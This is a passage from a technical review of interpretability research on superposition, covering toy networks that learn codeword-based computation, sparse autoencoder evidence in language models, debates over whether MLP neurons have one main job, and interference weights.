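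The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean measures how unevenly a network's error is spread across the features. This ratio is 0 if every feature has the same error, and 1 if half have no error and the other half share the same error. Under squared error the ratio was 0.999, so training still found the naive solution without the residual connection. Under the fourth power of the error it was 0.031, with low errors on all 100 features. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar ratios, between 0.028 and 0.046. The ratios varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds.

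The learned weights from features to neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword activate and the small negative weights keep the others at zero. When it is negative, its large weights push the codeword neurons below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero.

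The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard linear way to undo a matrix that has no exact inverse. Because codewords overlap little, this means reading each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it. The outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1. Shrinking them makes the active feature's output slightly wrong but reduces the false values that leak into the many inactive ones.

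To test the codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. In every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output switched to the second feature. The output therefore depends on which neurons are active and very little on their exact activations.

They also rebuilt the network from just the codewords and three numbers: one value for all the large weights, one for all the small weights and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. They then replaced the learned codewords with designed ones, and the result was just as good. The designed codewords had five neurons each, used every neuron equally often and had small overlaps.

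| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 56 |
| 50 features served, 50 ignored | 28 |
| The same, with a constant offset for the ignored features | 26 |
| Learned codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords and three numbers | 1.12 |
| Learned codewords and three numbers, with a trained output layer | 1.06 |
| Learned codewords, each input weight fitted separately | 1.05 |

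Without the step that reduced overlaps, the designed codes had 1.67 to 1.90 times the loss reached by training. So the loss depends a good deal on the overlaps but very little on which codewords are chosen.

The remaining gap comes from the individual input weights and the details of the output layer. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the large weights. But the best weights still varied almost as much with a designed code in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, and the researchers do not know why.

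This is the best-supported case of trained computation in superposition because it has a well-defined target, repeated runs, an intervention on the neurons and a rebuilt network that nearly matches the original. The learned code resembles the random subsets in the construction of Hänni and colleagues, although that construction computes ANDs of on-or-off features and this network computes ReLUs of continuous values. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, whose inputs were compressed into 500 dimensions, also spread its errors evenly, with a ratio of 0.06. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only the errors of that version, not the code.

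### A geometric check on the disputed networks

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, retrained the 50-neuron network under both losses and examined the directions that the input weights give to the features. They compared the average squared interference under the best linear readout with the lowest value possible for 100 features in 50 dimensions. Interference was within 0.1% of this minimum in the fourth-power networks and about 19 times the minimum in the squared-error networks. The gap also appeared in wider networks, up to 400 neurons.

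Being close to the minimum proves little by itself, because untrained random directions came within 2% of it. A stricter measure is how many features can be active at once before a linear rule fails to tell whether some feature is on. With 50 neurons, the limit was four features for the fourth-power code and three for random directions. With 400 neurons, it was ten and eight. Training therefore improved only modestly on random directions.

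Borobia and colleagues also found that the squared-error network behaved almost like a linear one. Its on-or-off decisions agreed with those of a linear readout on 99.1% of the test inputs, compared with 21.8% for the fourth-power network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test inputs were all 0 or 1, where ReLU(x) equals x. A network that did compute 50 ReLUs would also look linear on these inputs.

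The fourth-power network had a higher average squared error on its training task, about 0.00119 compared with 0.00083. Each network did better on the measure it was trained on. Whether computation in superposition is the better solution here depends on whether a few large errors are worse than many small ones.

### Other trained networks

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, found a similar code under a different loss. The network receives a weighted mixture of a few tokens (words or word pieces) from a vocabulary much larger than the width of its residual connection. It has to give each of those tokens the same probability and every other token none. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

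Training gave each token its own small set of neurons, like a codeword. The hidden layer evens out the activations, so that they mark every neuron in at least one input token's set. The network then gives the highest probability to every token whose whole set is marked. If the input tokens have the sets {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 9}, neurons 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 are marked. A third token with the set {2, 7, 9} would then also receive a high probability, although it was not in the input.

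A Bloom filter, a data structure for testing set membership, makes the same kind of error. It never misses a member but occasionally accepts a non-member. The trained network rarely made such errors, and when it did, the extra token took a share of the probability. Most theory of superposition assumes a small error on nearly every input, whereas this network is almost exact on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. Gibson could not fully explain the weights, in particular how they produce such nearly equal probabilities.

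Networks trained on universal AND have learned solutions that differ from the known constructions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of sparse inputs and restricted the number of hidden neurons to force an efficient solution. The network learned dense circuits, while the random-subset construction connects each neuron to only a small share of the inputs. Newgas calculated that the learned solution is more efficient than the theoretical constructions "at low sparsity". An earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (2025), also reported that the learned model differed from the sparse construction in key ways. The constructions are therefore poor predictors of the exact weights that training will produce, even on the task they were designed for.

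Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas built from pairwise ANDs. According to Shi and colleagues, the signs of the learned weights revealed how the networks routed inputs to the neurons for each output. This routing is closer to Adler and Shavit's design, which also sends the two features in a pair to a shared group of neurons.

A network can also compress a task without superposition. Two researchers designed a six-neuron network to recognise whether a first name and a last name together belong to one of eight famous athletes. In their design, each neuron activates for four of the athletes, and a valid name activates three neurons while a mismatched one activates fewer. When they trained a network of the same size, only a couple of its neurons worked this way.

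Other neurons worked in pairs and used a different method. The network gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, so that their sum, s, was zero for valid names. The two neurons computed ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), so one of them activated whenever s was not zero and pushed the output towards "no". This method needs only two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a first or last name. It works because the task requires only a single yes-or-no output. The two neurons do not identify the athlete, so a later layer could not use them to look up facts about that person.

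### Loss, task and architecture

The absolute-value network learned shared computation under squared error, so squared error does not prevent it in general. The difference probably lies in the output layer. The absolute-value network's outputs pass through a bias and a ReLU, which can remove interference, so the rank argument does not apply to them. The compressed-computation network's outputs are plain weighted sums, so all the interference counts as error. The absolute-value task also gave the features unequal importance, so the two experiments do not isolate the cause. Adding a ReLU to the compressed-computation network's outputs and retraining it under squared error would test this explanation.

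The effect of the loss is better established, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed only the loss exponent and kept the task and network the same. The effect of the task is clearest in the name-matching network, where a single yes-or-no output allowed a shortcut. A task with a separate output for each feature rules out that shortcut, though the network can still drop features.

All of these networks are shallow. The constructions for deep networks need error correction between layers, and none of the trained examples shows whether gradient descent would produce it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list this as an open question, along with whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers and bottlenecks.

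No one has proved that gradient training reaches any of the constructed solutions, either. Shi and colleagues conclude that the trained examples motivate a theory of learning but leave its conditions unresolved. A theorem would have to specify the loss, the task and the size of the network, since the same 50 neurons learned to ignore half the features under one loss exponent and to handle all of them under another.

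## What remains unexplained in real language models

Because the features of a language model are unknown, most of the evidence for superposition in real models is indirect. A direct demonstration would need:

- a list of features, stated in advance
- a readout that recovers more of these features than the layer has dimensions
- proof that the layer computes more of them than it has neurons, instead of receiving them from earlier layers
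- proof that later layers use the computed values

The list and the readout would be enough to establish storage. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the number of recovered features divided by d. They found that none of the studies of trained networks they surveyed had measured it.

The measurement could overcount features. If a layer stores the seven days of the week along separate directions, a readout can add five of them to get "weekday", which lengthens the list of recovered features without using any more capacity. The readout also has to be simple, because a layer's activations may largely determine the input text. A powerful decoder could then compute almost any property of the text, including ones the model never represents.

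### Evidence for storage

The largest feature counts come from sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using activations from the middle of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million learned directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Many directions had clear meanings. For example, one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. Changing the strength of such directions steered the model's behaviour.

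The researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so these totals are not counts of the model's features. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the directions never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. A large dictionary can also split one feature of the model into several narrower ones.

Some of the usual quality scores for autoencoders barely depend on the learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues review, froze some of an autoencoder's directions at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest on real activations. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well verbal descriptions predict when a direction is active, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts in the model, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

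Korznikov and colleagues also generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Another type recovered 99.9% of the directions.

Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also do well on common measures. This may be because text already has many sparse properties, which random layers largely preserve. Stricter tests do distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders to reconstruct the board from the activations of a chess-playing transformer. The best autoencoder scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for the same architecture with random weights. A linear probe scored 0.98, so the autoencoders still missed much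 of what the model represented.

More direct evidence comes from early layers of the Pythia language models, where single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. This is the expected result if the compound shares these neurons with other features, but Shi and colleagues point out that the neurons might instead represent finer features that the compound combines. The experiment did not test whether there were more features than neurons.

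### The scaling-law argument

Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of superposition in how a model's loss depends on its width, d. If feature directions are spread evenly through d dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/d. Interference adds squared error in proportion to these squared overlaps, so the loss it causes should scale as 1/d and halve when the width doubles. Their toy model followed this rule when it stored most of its features in superposition. In open language models, the fitted exponent α in 1/d^α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

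The prediction depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall with rank. If they follow a power law with a large enough exponent α, the exponent in the toy model approaches 2(α − 1) instead. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and found that token frequencies have α near 1, which is in the range where the simple rule should hold.

The evidence that real models are in this regime comes from the output head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token. Overlap is unavoidable there because the vocabulary is much larger than the width. The analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where the features are unknown, and other mechanisms could also make loss fall with width. A stronger test would vary the feature statistics and check whether the exponent changes as predicted.

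### Evidence for computation

In 2024, Samuel Marks reported that linear probes on language models could read the XOR of seemingly unrelated concepts, which a model would appear to have no reason to compute. These XORs may be by-products that no later layer uses, since even random layers make such combinations readable. An experimenter could test this by changing the XOR signal while leaving the two concepts alone, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if later layers used the XOR.

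Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel looked for signs of error correction in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They moved an activation away from its original value in small steps and measured the effect on later activations and the output. Small moves had little effect, but beyond a certain distance the effect grew quickly. This distance was shorter for moves towards another real activation than for moves in random directions.

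Error correction would produce such a plateau, because it removes small errors but not a change from one set of features to another. However, a network without superposition could also benefit from ignoring small disturbances. The plateau also does not show whether any layer restores individual feature values, which the constructions for deep networks require.

### One main job per neuron

In the toy network trained on fourth powers, each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. If language models computed in the same way, most of their neurons should contribute to several unrelated things. Several 2026 studies of MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons, suggest otherwise. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream.

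Marks and colleagues (2025) explained most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement with about 100 sparse autoencoder directions, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour. The results may differ because Arora, Wu and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead of the MLP's outputs.

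In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to be extensions of one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

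Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. This cutoff matters because a neuron could contribute to other features mainly through weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weak activations matter in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

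A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 7.8% figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested excludes an expert that is always on. Counting that expert raises the share kept to about 18%. These results qualify the claim that neuron activity is sparse, but they do not show whether each neuron has one main job.

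*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

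Together, these findings are evidence that MLP layers do not assign features to neurons more or less at random. They do not settle whether the layers compute more functions than they have neurons, because nobody has counted the functions. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. Different combinations of such neurons could produce more facts than there are neurons, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

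### Why the residual stream may differ

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She earlier helped work out how to pack many circuits into shared neurons. She now argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream.

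The size of Llama-3.1-8B illustrates that need. Its 32 layers have 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 altogether, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If even 1% of these neurons wrote distinct features that had to remain available at the same time, there would be more features than dimensions. This does not prove that the residual stream uses superposition, because many neurons may write similar vectors and later layers can erase what earlier ones wrote. But it could use superposition even if each neuron had only one job.

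### Interference in the weights

Overlap in the residual stream also makes circuits harder to read from a model's weights. Researchers can estimate how strongly feature A in one layer drives feature B in a later one by multiplying the weights by A's direction and measuring the result along B's. This number is called a virtual weight. Suppose B should respond only to A, with a weight of 1. If the direction of an unrelated feature C has an overlap of 0.2 with A's, the virtual weight from C to B is 0.2 instead of 0.

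The connection does affect B, which receives 0.2 whenever C is active at strength 1. The network can tolerate this if C is rarely active or if a later threshold removes such small inputs. But someone reading the weights would still see the connection, even though it serves no purpose. Olah and colleagues (2025) call such connections interference weights.

Small overlaps add up to many false connections. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and B should respond to ten of them with a weight of 1 each. The virtual weights from all the other features would typically be around 0.05 in size, and more than 2,000 of them would exceed 0.15. You couldn't tell a useful connection of strength 0.15 from these by size alone.

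According to Shi and colleagues, Olah and colleagues built toy models that mix useful and interference weights, and their weight distribution resembled one measured in a one-layer language model. For one feature of that language model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, and a second toy model reproduced the overlap. Olah and colleagues describe their report as low-confidence. If they are right, even a complete list of feature directions would not be enough to read a model's circuits from its weights.

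### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by splitting the weights themselves into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. The method that Braun and colleagues tested on the 50-neuron network recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some with features in superposition.

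Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied a later version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. VPD split 28 million of these parameters into 38,912 small pieces, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 were live. The live count stayed about the same when they allowed between half and four times as many pieces. In transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers, the number of live units grew with dictionary size. This difference suggests that VPD is less likely than transcoders are to split one mechanism into many.

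VPD found fewer live pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which Linsefors cites as another reason to doubt superposition there. This is suggestive, but it comes from one small model, and the decomposition is imperfect. Removing any combination of the pieces VPD marks as unimportant should have little effect, but after 320 steps of searching, Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. No one has tested whether VPD separates useful weights from interference when the correct separation is known.

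### Doubts about the theory's assumptions

Real activations may be less sparse than the theorems need. If the autoencoder figures for Claude 3 Sonnet are roughly right, k = 300 features are active out of n = 12 million. Then k log n is about 5,000, a plausible width for a large model, but the worst-case figure, k² log n, is about 1.5 million. The error-corrected circuits would need n^(2/3)k² neurons, which is almost 5 billion, or several hundred per feature. These estimates ignore constant factors, but they suggest that storage in superposition is feasible at this sparsity, while the known construction for deep computation would save no neurons.

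Some features also seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent days, months and years as circles in two-dimensional subspaces, and that changing the activations within these subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks. But correlated one-dimensional features can also produce circles, as in Prieto and colleagues' word-storage model, so the interpretation is disputed. Anthropic researchers argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread that multidimensional features would require little change to most interpretability work. A failure of linearity, the assumption that features combine by addition and scale with their strength, would be far more serious.

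In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together. Training can search for vectors unlike any the model normally produces, so ordinary activations could still be close to sums of features. But the results show that a direction need not have the same meaning at every strength.

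Most of the theory covers layers of neurons and leaves out attention, which moves information between tokens. The circuit-tracing methods that replace MLP layers with transcoders usually hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot explain how the model computes those patterns. VPD decomposes attention weights, and some of the resulting pieces span several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. A feature spread over several heads would be hard to find by studying each head separately.

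Features may also be spread over several layers. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that read from and write to several layers at once, and found features that were substantially present in most layers. Several layers may build such a feature together, or one layer may create it and later layers amplify it. The bounds on storage all assume a single layer of width d, and Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features that several layers represent jointly.
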